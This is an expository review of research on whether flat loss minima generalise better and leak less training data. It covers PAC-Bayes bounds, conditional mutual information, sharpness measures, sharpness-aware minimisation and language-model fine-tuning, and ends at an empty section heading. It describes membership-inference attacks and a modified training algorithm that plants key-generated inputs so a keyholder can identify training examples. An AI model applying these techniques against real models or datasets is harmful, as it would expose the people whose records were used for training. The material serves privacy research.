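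In a direction with curvature $a$, the loss stays within $\delta$ of its minimum for a distance of $\sqrt{2\delta/a}$. Multiplying the curvature by 100 makes this distance 10 times shorter, so specifying a position to that precision takes one more decimal digit. This is the 3.3-bit difference between the sharp parabola and the flat one. For several perpendicular directions with curvatures $\lambda_i$, the number of bits needed is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2 \lambda_i$ plus a constant.

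The bit count therefore depends on the product of the curvatures. Compared with a minimum with curvatures 1 and 1, one with curvatures 100 and 1 takes 3.3 more bits, and one with curvatures 60 and 60 takes 5.9 more. The 60-and-60 minimum takes the most bits even though its largest eigenvalue is lower than that of the 100-and-1 minimum.

Hinton and van Camp expected a network to generalise well if its weights held much less information than the training outputs. This condition is demanding for a modern network. The labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images hold about 166,000 bits, and the C2 network of Keskar and colleagues has about 15 million weights, so the average weight would have to add well under 0.01 bits to the description. The network would have to work with nearly all its weights set to almost any values that $P$ makes likely. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018)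 reports that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to describe their parameters are counted, so some large networks have short descriptions.

A short description implies good generalisation only under further assumptions. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber assumed that every minimum of the training error lies close to weights that would suit the full, unknown data, and that the full data don't require all the weights to be precise. If a task does need precise weights, a flat minimum may be the wrong choice.

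Their simplest experiment satisfied both assumptions. Networks were trained on 200 noisy points to predict whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero, and the noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten ordinary networks had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten networks trained for flatness were within 0.25 points of it. Training for flatness had also switched off the irrelevant vertical coordinate and all but one of the networks' hidden units, so the lower error may have come from using a simpler function.

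### A bound on the test loss

PAC-Bayes theory turns the cost of noisy weights into a guarantee about new data. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use a version that McAllester published in 2013:

$$\mathbf{E}\left[L_{\text{test}}(q)\right] \le \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\;\mathbf{E}\left[L_{\text{train}}(q) + \frac{\lambda L_{\max}}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

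- $q$ is the distribution of the noisy weights after training. $L_{\text{train}}(q)$ and $L_{\text{test}}(q)$ are the average losses of networks drawn from it.
- $p$ is the prior, a distribution over weights that has to be independent of the training data.
- $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the description cost from the previous section, summed over all the weights if their noise is independent.
- $N$ is the number of training examples, and $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss on one example.
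- $\lambda$ is any number above ½, fixed in advance. It sets how heavily the description cost counts.
- $\mathbf{E}$ is an average over possible training sets.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, so $L_{\max} = 1$, and take $\lambda = 1$ and 50,000 examples. If the noisy network has a training error of 2% and a description cost of 2,500 nats, its expected test error is at most $2 \times (0.02 + 0.05) = 14\%$. With a cost of 25,000 nats, the bound is 104%, which researchers call vacuous because an error rate can never exceed 100%. A network with 15 million weights reaches that cost at only 0.0017 nats per weight.

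Flatness helps because a flat minimum can take more noise before the training loss rises. The next table gives the contribution of a single weight when $p$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise raises the training loss by 0.005.

| Weight | Curvature | Standard deviation of the noise | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 nats |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 4.2 nats |
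| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 6.3 nats |

For the weight of 0.5, raising the curvature from 1 to 100 adds 2.3 nats, the same 3.3 bits as before. But the flat minimum at 3 has a higher total than the sharp minimum at 0.5, because it is farther from the centre of the prior. Flatness lowers the bound only if the flatter minimum isn't also farther from the prior's centre.

Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to small networks in 2002. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks came from Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). Dziugaite and Roy searched directly for a distribution of noisy weights that made the bound small. Their networks had millions of weights but were trained on only tens of thousands of examples.

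Their guarantee covers a network that draws its weights at random, whereas developers normally release one fixed set of weights. A bound is also only an upper limit on test error, so if the bound is 14% for a flat minimum and 104% for a sharp one, the sharp one may still have the lower test error.

### From short descriptions to information about the data

Achille and Soatto applied the same idea to what the weights reveal. They split the expected cross-entropy loss into four parts:

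- the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true distribution of the data;
- the loss from useful information that the weights have failed to capture;
- the loss from using the captured information inefficiently;
- minus the information that the weights hold about the training labels beyond what the true distribution explains.

The last part is memorisation. Because of the minus sign, a network can lower its training loss just by memorising more.

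This part is hard to compute, so Achille and Soatto limited a larger quantity, the mutual information $I(w;\mathcal{D})$ between the weights $w$ and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. It measures how much the weights reveal about the dataset, including general facts about the task. The information needed for general facts levels off as the dataset grows, but memorising random labels takes an amount proportional to the number of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with a strong enough penalty on this information could no longer fit random labels, and this happened at about the penalty strength the theory predicted.

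They then proved a proposition titled "Flat minima have low information". For a network with $K$ weights $\hat{w}$ and Hessian $H$, it has the form

$$I(w;\mathcal{D}) \le \frac{K}{2}\left[\ln \lVert\hat{w}\rVert^2 + \ln \mathrm{tr}\,H\right] + \text{constant}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Dividing every curvature by 100 lowers this ceiling by 2.3 nats per weight. Achille and Soatto also cite work by Chaudhari and Soatto in which stochastic gradient descent, under certain conditions, limits a similar quantity by an amount that depends on the learning rate and batch size. Together, the two results would connect batch size to information in the weights.

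The proposition gives sharp minima a higher upper bound on the information they hold, but it doesn't show that they hold more. Achille and Soatto also point out that the converse need not hold. The constant is arbitrary, because their prior spreads its probability over an infinite range of scales and can't add up to one. They describe their bound on test error as vacuous for the same reason.

A more serious problem for privacy is that the proof multiplies every weight by random noise, chosen to balance accuracy against information, and ordinary training does not add this noise. A released network normally stores its flat weights with as many digits as its sharp ones. The argument shows that a developer could discard digits without much harm, but an attacker who downloads the model receives all of them.

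Without noise, mutual information can be infinite even for a harmless algorithm. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, give the example of an algorithm that outputs the average of its data. Their alternative, conditional mutual information (CMI), measures how well someone could pick the training examples out from decoys:

1. Draw $n$ pairs of examples.
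2. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other becomes the decoy.
3. Train a model on the chosen examples.
4. Show someone all the pairs and the model, and measure how much the model tells them about the coin tosses.

CMI lies between 0 and $n$ bits. If losses range from 0 to 1, the expected train-test gap in loss is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, with CMI in nats. Guessing the coin tosses is a form of membership inference, so a low CMI also limits an attacker's average success.

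A low CMI does not protect every individual. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 50,000 patients, and the model reveals the complete records of 100 patients and nothing about anyone else. Its CMI is 100 bits, or 69 nats, which limits the expected generalisation gap to about 5.3 percentage points, so the model generalises fairly well despite exposing those 100 patients completely.

Steinke and Zakynthinou show that several properties lead to a low CMI, including compression and differential privacy, but flatness is not among them. Flatness might still lead to a low CMI through compression, because the CMI can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify the released model. For C2, even one bit per weight would give a limit of 15 million bits, while the CMI for 50,000 training examples can't exceed 50,000 bits anyway. To get a useful limit, the developer would have to use flatness to compress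 the whole network to far fewer than 50,000 bits, and then release the compressed version.

### From the train-test gap to an attack

If flatness does reduce the train-test gap, it also weakens the simplest membership attacks. Yeom and colleagues proved the link between the gap and one such attack for any loss with a maximum value $B$. Their attacker answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example. The attack advantage is the difference between how often it gives this answer for new data and for training data, which equals the gap in average loss divided by $B$. If the loss only records whether the model is right or wrong, the attacker answers "member" whenever the model is right.

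Keskar's C1 network shows how much batch size changes the result. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Small batch | Large batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members flagged as members | 999 | 997 |
| Non-members flagged as members | 800 | 773 |
| Attack advantage | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Correct answers overall | 59.9% | 61.2% |

The large-batch network leaks slightly more to this attacker because it is less accurate on new images. Its box sharpness is about 25 times higher, but the attack does not use sharpness.

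Yeom and colleagues considered models that predict a number and whose errors follow a bell curve. If the curve is twice as wide on new data as on training data, an attacker who knows both widths can achieve an advantage of 0.32 from the size of the error alone.

These results measure the advantage of particular attacks, and a better attack may have a much larger advantage. In an extreme case, Yeom and colleagues altered the training algorithm so that anyone with a key can identify the training examples. For each training example, the algorithm uses the key to generate a random-looking input and label, and adds the pair to the training data. An attacker with the key can generate the same input from a person's record and check whether the model returns the matching label. With ten categories and five keys, a non-member would pass all five checks by chance about once in 100,000 attempts.

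The planted inputs almost never resemble real ones, so the model behaves nearly normally on everything else. Yeom and colleagues trained image networks this way, and the attack worked with little loss of accuracy.

### The same model at different sharpness

Li and colleagues found that the scale of the weights can distort sharpness in networks with batch normalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) had already shown this for networks without normalisation.

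The model $f(x) = abx$ multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the training set is a single example with input 1 and output 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. At any such point, the Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues $a^2 + b^2$ and 0.

| Weights $(a, b)$ | Function | Largest curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | $f(x) = x$ | 2 |
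| (4, 0.25) | $f(x) = x$ | 16.1 |
| (10, 0.1) | $f(x) = x$ | 100.01 |

An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs gets the same answers from all three models, so any such attack works equally well against each of them, regardless of their raw sharpness.

The same trick works in networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output the same. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum of such a network with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima with arbitrarily large top eigenvalues. In deep networks, many eigenvalues can rise at once.

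Other definitions have similar problems. If flatness is the volume of the region where the loss stays low, every minimum of these networks is infinitely flat, because the region includes infinitely many rescaled copies of the minimum. Keskar's box score fails for a different reason. Shrinking the first layer enough brings the point where that layer's weights are all zero inside the search region. The network ignores its input at that point, so the score is at least the value given by the loss of a constant output. Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct a similar counterexample for Keskar's searches in random slices, at least for plain rectified networks.

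Rescaling could also happen during ordinary training. With a learning rate of 0.1, full-batch gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 20, so it can't settle at (10, 0.1) but could settle at (4, 0.25) or (1, 1). Raising the learning rate can therefore reduce sharpness by rebalancing the weights, without changing the model's outputs. Some of the drop in sharpness that researchers measure with small batches may come from this rebalancing.

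Low sharpness is more informative than high sharpness in this example. Since $a^2 + b^2$ is never less than $2ab$, the curvature is at least 2 for any pair with a product of 1, and at least 10 for any pair with a product of 5. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) extends this to deeper networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Their sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one layer has small enough weights, but it has a lower limit that grows with depth, which is $L$ for a product of $L$ weights fitted to 1.

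Normalisation removes even this lower limit, because enlarging the weights of a normalised network flattens any minimum without changing the function the network computes. Dinh and colleagues showed this for weight normalisation, which rescales a unit's weights to a standard length before using them.

### Measures that ignore the scale of the weights

An obvious fix is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights, for instance by multiplying the curvature along each weight by the square of that weight. At (1, 1), this gives 1 for both weights. At (10, 0.1), the curvature is 0.01 along $a$ and 100 along $b$, which gives $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ for $a$ and $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ for $b$. The corrected plots of Li and colleagues follow a similar principle, and *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several proposals for a measure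 that rescaling can't change.

The description-length argument already partly avoids the problem. At (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each weight raises the loss by about 0.01. At (10, 0.1), noise with a standard deviation of 1 on $a$ and 0.01 on $b$ has the same effect. So $a$ can be ten times less precise but $b$ must be ten times more precise, and the total number of digits stays the same.

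Whether the full description length of the weights stays the same depends on the prior. Achille and Soatto's prior treats all scales alike, so the description length depends only on the noise relative to the weight, which is 10% in all four cases. Their upper bound uses raw curvature and is 7.8 nats higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), which shows how loose the bound can be. Under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1, the weight of 10 would add 50 nats through its distance from zero alone.

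Smith and Le offered a Bayesian version of the repair. The evidence for a model includes an "Occam factor", which penalises the model if only a small part of the plausible weights fit the training data. This factor penalises sharp minima, but rewriting the model in different parameters doesn't change it, because the prior changes along with the parameters. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) under a fixed prior is a different operation, and the result again depends on how plausible the prior makes a weight of 10.

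Measures that correct only for scale can still change when the same model is written in another way. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$. At its minimum, the curvature times the squared weight is 1. If the model stores the cube root $v$ instead, so that $w = v^3$, it can represent the same functions, but the measure rises to 9.

A perfectly invariant measure of flatness would give identical models the same value, but it would still have to predict which of two different models generalises better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* and found that whether flatness implies good generalisation depends on the architecture and the data. In some settings, it provably does. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms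 that minimise sharpness also fail to find networks that generalise well. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks generalise badly but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

### An attacker who can read the weights

Anyone who downloads a model can inspect its weights as well as its outputs. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved in 2019 that the weights add nothing to the best possible membership attack, assuming the probability of ending training at particular weights depends only on the training loss. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that this assumption doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent. Under the paper's own assumptions, the best attack needs the weights and the inverse Hessian.

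The reason is that adding example $i$ to the training data moves the minimum by a distance of about $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i\rVert / N$. Gradient noise meanwhile scatters the final weights around the minimum. Without momentum or weight decay, and at a modest learning rate, the variance of the scatter in each direction is about $\eta L_*/B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is now the batch size and $L_*$ is the training loss at the minimum. The attacker's task becomes easier as the shift grows relative to the scatter:

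$$\left(\frac{\text{shift}}{\text{scatter}}\right)^2 \approx \frac{B}{\eta L_*}\left\lVert\frac{H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i}{N}\right\rVert^2$$

Batch size also affects leakage directly, regardless of flatness. A larger batch or a lower learning rate reduces the scatter in the weights, so each example's effect on them is easier to detect. This supports the idea that small batches protect privacy, but not the usual explanation that they do so by finding flatter minima.

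The Hessian makes a training example shift the minimum further in flat directions than in steep ones, which is the opposite of what the description-length argument suggests. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, an example with a gradient of 1 moves the minimum by 0.001 in a direction with curvature 1, but only by 0.00001 in a direction with curvature 100. Gradients tend to be larger in steep directions, and if they grow with the square root of the curvature, as the theory implies, the difference is tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Rounding the flat weights could erase the larger shift, but the released weights have not been rounded this way.

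Suri and colleagues turned their formula into an attack that did better than existing ones in simple settings. Their theory assumes that the loss is close to quadratic, that training has reached a steady state and that leaving out one example barely changes the Hessian. They expect the last assumption to hold unless the example is an outlier, but outliers are often the examples most at risk. The formula also fails when the training loss at the minimum is zero, because the predicted scatter disappears.

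Theorems about linear models give further reasons for doubt, even when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, studied linear regression on normally distributed data, with more parameters than training examples. Membership inference became easier with more parameters. It also became easier with a stronger penalty on large weights, although one might expect that penalty to reduce memorisation. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, proved that penalising sharpness can also increase the attacker's advantage in a linear model that fits its training data exactly.

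## Studies of whether flatness predicts or causes lower test error

If flat minima generalise better, a measure of flatness should predict which of several trained networks will do best on new data. Training that seeks flat minima should also lower test error. Researchers have tested the first claim on thousands of networks, and the second with a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

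### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and dropout (switching off random units during training). This gave 2,187 networks, and repeats brought the total to more than 10,000. Each run stopped when its training loss reached about 0.01, so all the networks fitted the training data about equally well. Their train-test gaps were still very different.

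They then checked how well each of about 40 measures ranked the networks by train-test gap. They scored each measure with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A score of 0.5 means three pairs in four are in the right order, and guessing scores 0 on average.

A measure can do well on this score by tracking a single setting. A hypothetical measure that ranked networks only by depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the score among networks that differed in only one setting.

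| Measure | Only batch size differs | Only learning rate differs | Only dropout differs | All networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.484 |
| Sharpness under random changes, relative to weight size | 0.490 | 0.505 | −0.215 | 0.365 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.119 | 0.311 |
| A bound based on the largest singular values of the layers | −0.262 | −0.665 | −0.762 | −0.537 |
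| The setting itself | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.969 | |

The measure in the first row, which is close to Keskar's box measure, did best overall. It is the distance the weights can move, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%, so a shorter distance means a sharper minimum.

The last row gives the accuracy of simple rules of thumb, such as "the smaller the batch, the smaller the gap". When only the batch size differed, this rule was right for about 83% of pairs, and predictions from sharpness were right for about 79%. If batch size affected the gap only through sharpness, an accurate measure of sharpness should predict the gap at least as well as batch size does. So either the measure is too rough, or batch size also affects the gap in some other way.

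The batch sizes were 32, 64 and 128, so the study provides little evidence about the batches of thousands that Keskar and colleagues used. Because a setting can change both sharpness and the gap, Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information sharpness adds about the gap once one or two of the settings are known. Worst-case sharpness relative to weight size again ranked first. But in its least favourable case, knowing which of two networks was sharper removed only about 5% of the uncertainty about which had the larger gap.

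### Failures hidden by averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average score can hide complete failures. They trained 10,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with ten networks for each configuration. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one setting, which gave 100 comparisons per pair, and counted how often each of 24 measures wrongly predicted whether test error would rise or fall.

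Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of configurations. One flatness measure, for example, did well when networks grew from three blocks of layers to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, many measures were reliable for about 90% of the pairs.

Being right for every pair is a harsh standard for a practical predictor. But Dziugaite and colleagues wanted to test whether a measure can explain test error by itself, and a complete failure shows that it can't. However, their flatness measures used random changes to the weights rather than the worst-case search that had done best for Jiang and colleagues, and they kept the batch size fixed.

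They excluded pairs whose difference in test error was too small to measure reliably, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of network width. Jiang and colleagues had not excluded such pairs, so some scores in their earlier ranking partly reflect chance differences.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) extended these tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its size. This avoids the objection that rescaling the weights can change sharpness without changing the network's predictions.

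| Networks | How they differed | Relation between adaptive sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Weight decay, augmentation, dropout and similar settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training and other settings | No useful prediction on ImageNet; negative on altered versions of ImageNet |
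| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned to compare sentences | Random seed only | At most 0.04, on ordinary and unusual test sentences |

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a new task. A negative relation means the flatter networks made more errors. The BERT result is striking because there were large differences in error to predict, from about 45% to 95% on one set of unusual sentences.

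In the CLIP experiments, the learning rate probably caused the differences in both sharpness and test error. Higher learning rates led to flatter minima, but they also changed more of what CLIP had learned from its original, much larger dataset. That earlier learning helps with unfamiliar kinds of image, which may explain why the flatter networks did worse on them.

To test whether transformers, large datasets or incomplete training explained their earlier results, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. When they pooled the augmentation groups, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers, the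 correlation was poor even within groups, and reached −0.68 for one version.

Adaptive sharpness fell consistently as the learning rate rose. The learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay all affect the amount of noise in training, and many studies of sharpness vary exactly these settings to produce different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that such studies keep finding essentially one trend. Several successful comparisons may therefore be weaker evidence than they look.

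They also used a simple model to show why no sharpness measure should work in every setting. Each output weight in this model is the product of two trained weights. Under simplifying assumptions, one form of average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the output weights' absolute values, and the worst-case form equals the largest of them. Output weights of (3, 0, 0) give 3 on both measures, while (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) gives 3.6 on the first and 1.2 on the second. The first solution is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which solution generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or all three.

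A possible reply is that adaptive sharpness is the wrong measure for transformers. A transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each part of the input affects the others, uses two matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse leaves the product unchanged. If the matrices have 64 columns, the weights can move in $64^2 = 4{,}096$ independent directions without affecting the output. Adaptive sharpness corrects for changes in scale, but not for the other directions.

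In *Hide & Seek* (2025), da Silva, Dangel and Oore treat all equivalent sets of weights as a single point and measure distances along curved paths between such points. On large vision transformers and language models, their "geodesic sharpness" correlated more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they knew of. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from how sharpness was measured. A training setting could still drive both sharpness and generalisation, and the measure will be useful as a predictor only if the correlation has the same direction across groups of models.

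*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a minimum that fits the training data, the minimum has limited sharpness after correction for such symmetries. Limited sharpness makes the network's output change smoothly with its input, which gives a bound on test error. The bound assumes, roughly, that new examples lie close to training examples, and the rare examples that matter most for memorisation are the least likely to meet that condition.

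### Better networks in sharper minima

In MNIST experiments by Fan and colleagues, a basic network reached 97.7% test accuracy when trained on all 60,000 images and 67.5% when trained on 60. The less accurate network was in the flatter minimum when flatness was measured on those 60 images.

That comparison changes the amount of training data, but another of their experiments keeps it fixed. They trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, using a third of all possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose greatly, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The volume of the low-loss region around the weights shrank steadily throughout, so the network generalised better as its minimum became sharper.

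Grokking fits poorly with the claim that flat minima memorise less. Earlier in training, the network had a larger train-test gap and so memorised more, even though its minimum was flatter. Fan and colleagues suggest that the network later uses a simple rule that needs precise weights. They didn't see the large reduction in the minimum's volume when they trained longer on MNIST, so it may be specific to tasks with an exact rule.

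In other experiments in the same work, however, adding mislabelled images to the training data led the networks to smaller, sharper minima of the loss on the correctly labelled images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding about 3% was usually enough for a noticeable difference. Most sharp minima therefore seem to generalise badly, although some of the best solutions are also sharp.

Sharpness is most informative for comparing convolutional networks that share an architecture, training data and augmentation but differ in learning rate or batch size. In these comparisons, worst-case sharpness relative to the size of the weights has the best record of predicting test error. It predicts test error poorly when augmentation differs or the networks are transformers. Independent researchers have not yet tested geodesic sharpness as much.

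### Training for flatness

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, found a cheap approximation to a method that Keskar and colleagues had rejected as too costly. SAM aims to minimise the worst loss near the current weights,

$$\max_{\lVert d \rVert \le \rho} L(w + d)$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the search, usually together with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a flat minimum has a curvature of 1 and a loss of 0.01, and a sharp one has a curvature of 100 and a loss of 0. Ordinary training would prefer the sharp minimum. With $\rho = 0.1$, the worst nearby loss is 0.015 at the flat minimum and 0.5 at the sharp one, so SAM would prefer the flat one.

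Each update has two steps. Take a single weight at 0.2 on a parabola with curvature 10, a learning rate of 0.05 and $\rho = 0.1$:

1. Compute the gradient, which is $10 \times 0.2 = 2$, and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to 0.3.
2. Compute the gradient there, which is 3. Go back to 0.2 and use this second gradient for the update, giving $0.2 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0.05$.

Ordinary gradient descent would have moved to 0.1. With many weights, the first step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction of the gradient. SAM computes two gradients per update, so each update takes about twice as much computation.

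Foret and colleagues allowed for this by also training the ordinary networks for twice as many epochs and reporting whichever result was better. They tuned $\rho$ on part of the training data and ran each configuration five times. Some of their test errors were:

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, ordinary / SAM | CIFAR-100, ordinary / SAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet, 200 epochs, basic augmentation | 3.5% / 2.7% | 18.8% / 16.5% |
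| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, stronger augmentation | 2.2% / 1.6% | 16.1% / 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 4.0% / 2.7% | 19.7% / 14.6% |

These differences are much larger than the uncertainty in the averages, which was at most 0.4 points. SAM improved accuracy even in networks that already used several other methods against overfitting. Fan and colleagues later confirmed on smaller problems that SAM found larger low-loss regions and modestly improved test accuracy.

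### Other reasons SAM might work

SAM changes the whole course of training, so its success could come from something other than the flatness of the final minimum. There were hints of this in the original experiments. The exact gradient of SAM's objective includes a curvature term, which Foret and colleagues left out to save time. When they put it back in an initial test, performance got worse. If SAM's gains came only from lowering worst-case loss, following the objective more accurately should have helped.

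SAM also worked better when each processor computed the uphill step from only its share of the batch. This version limits the sharpness of the loss on small groups of examples rather than on the full training set.

Wen and colleagues found that, in some settings, SAM-like algorithms produced two-layer networks that generalised well even though other equally flat networks generalised badly. This also suggests that generalisation depends on something besides flatness.

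SAM's larger gains on mislabelled data may have an explanation other than flatness. *ASAM* (2021), which introduced a version of SAM that adjusts for the scale of the weights, compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with some training labels randomised. SAM raised the best test accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 94.5% to 94.8% with correct labels, and from 82.5% to 86.6% with 60% label noise. If these best accuracies occurred partway through training, the flatness of the final minimum can't account for them.

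*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (Baek et al., 2024) found that SAM gives more weight to examples that already have a low loss. These are mostly correctly labelled, because networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first.

A two-category linear classifier shows how this happens when SAM takes a separate uphill step for each example. The strength of an example's gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of its given label. Suppose the uphill step lowers the log-odds of every label by 1:

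| Example | $p$ before the step | Gradient strength before | Gradient strength after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly labelled | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The correct example now has 2.5 times as much influence on the update as before, while the mislabelled one has only 3% more. The network therefore learns from correct examples for longer before it starts to fit the wrong labels, and this does not depend on the curvature of the final minimum.

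Baek and colleagues attribute more of SAM's benefit in deeper networks to its limits on the size of internal signals and last-layer weights throughout training. Imitating only part of this effect preserved most of SAM's performance. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) instead emphasises that SAM weakens some of the gradients that lead a network to fit wrong labels, and proposes a variant that strengthens this effect. Both explanations concern what the network learns during training, and they may not explain SAM's gains on correctly labelled data, where there are few wrong labels to resist.

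### Flatness in language models

A language model trained on most of its text only once has almost no train-test gap for flatness to reduce. Recent work has therefore studied what happens when developers later change the model or use it for other tasks. Flatness matters more directly in fine-tuning because the weights move. A change of $d$ in the weights raises the loss on the original text by about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss.

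*Nexus* (2026) presents a training method meant to bring a model's weights closer to the minima of many separate tasks. After 50,000 updates of a one-billion-weight model, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1.6 with this method and 8.3 with a standard optimiser. Moving the weights by 0.1 in the direction of greatest curvature would raise the loss by about 0.008 with the new method and 0.042 with the standard optimiser. The method improved performance on later tasks at the same pretraining loss, but the paper does not establish how much of the improvement came from flatness and how much from being closer to the tasks' minima.

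*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that SAM and higher peak learning rates can help models learn a new task while forgetting less of what they knew. Flatness can explain this only if fine-tuning moves the weights a short enough distance for the quadratic formula to apply, and the training method lowers curvature in the direction of that movement. The paper notes that neither condition is guaranteed. SAM can lower the sum of the eigenvalues without lowering curvature in that direction.

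Exact curvature is also hard to compute for models of this size. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimates it by perturbing the weights and measuring the change in loss. In a model with 14 million weights, small enough to check the estimate against the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the estimate closely followed that eigenvalue throughout pretraining.

The flattest region isn't necessarily the best place to finish pretraining. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisy training tends to reach wide basins and less noisy training reaches deeper ones with lower loss. If a model sees its text only once, a developer may reasonably accept a narrower basin to get the lower loss.

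### Changing sharpness and nothing else

The cleanest test of whether sharpness causes test error would change sharpness alone. Rescaling the weights does this for raw curvature, and test error stays the same, so raw curvature can't be the cause by itself. Dziugaite and colleagues make a similar point about linear classifiers. The length of the weight vector can help to bound test error, yet multiplying it by ten after training leaves every classification unchanged.

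Measures that do not depend on scale avoid this objection, but changing them usually means changing what the network computes. Another property of the new function, or the path training took to reach it, could then be responsible for the better accuracy. A failed intervention would be just as hard to interpret, because penalising a measure may bring no improvement when ordinary training already keeps it low, as Jiang and colleagues note.

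The evidence that flatness causes lower test error would be more convincing if SAM, smaller batches and higher learning rates all gave the same test error whenever they reached the same flatness. Existing results make this unlikely. Keskar's large-batch networks trained with data augmentation stayed sharp but lost no accuracy, and many of the CIFAR-10 vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

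## Experiments that measure memorisation as batch size and learning rate change

Several groups have varied the batch size or the learning rate and measured memorisation directly, instead of inferring it from test error. Three studies of generative models found more memorisation with larger batches, although the effect was large in one and slight in another. The results for learning rate conflict.

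### Planted sequences

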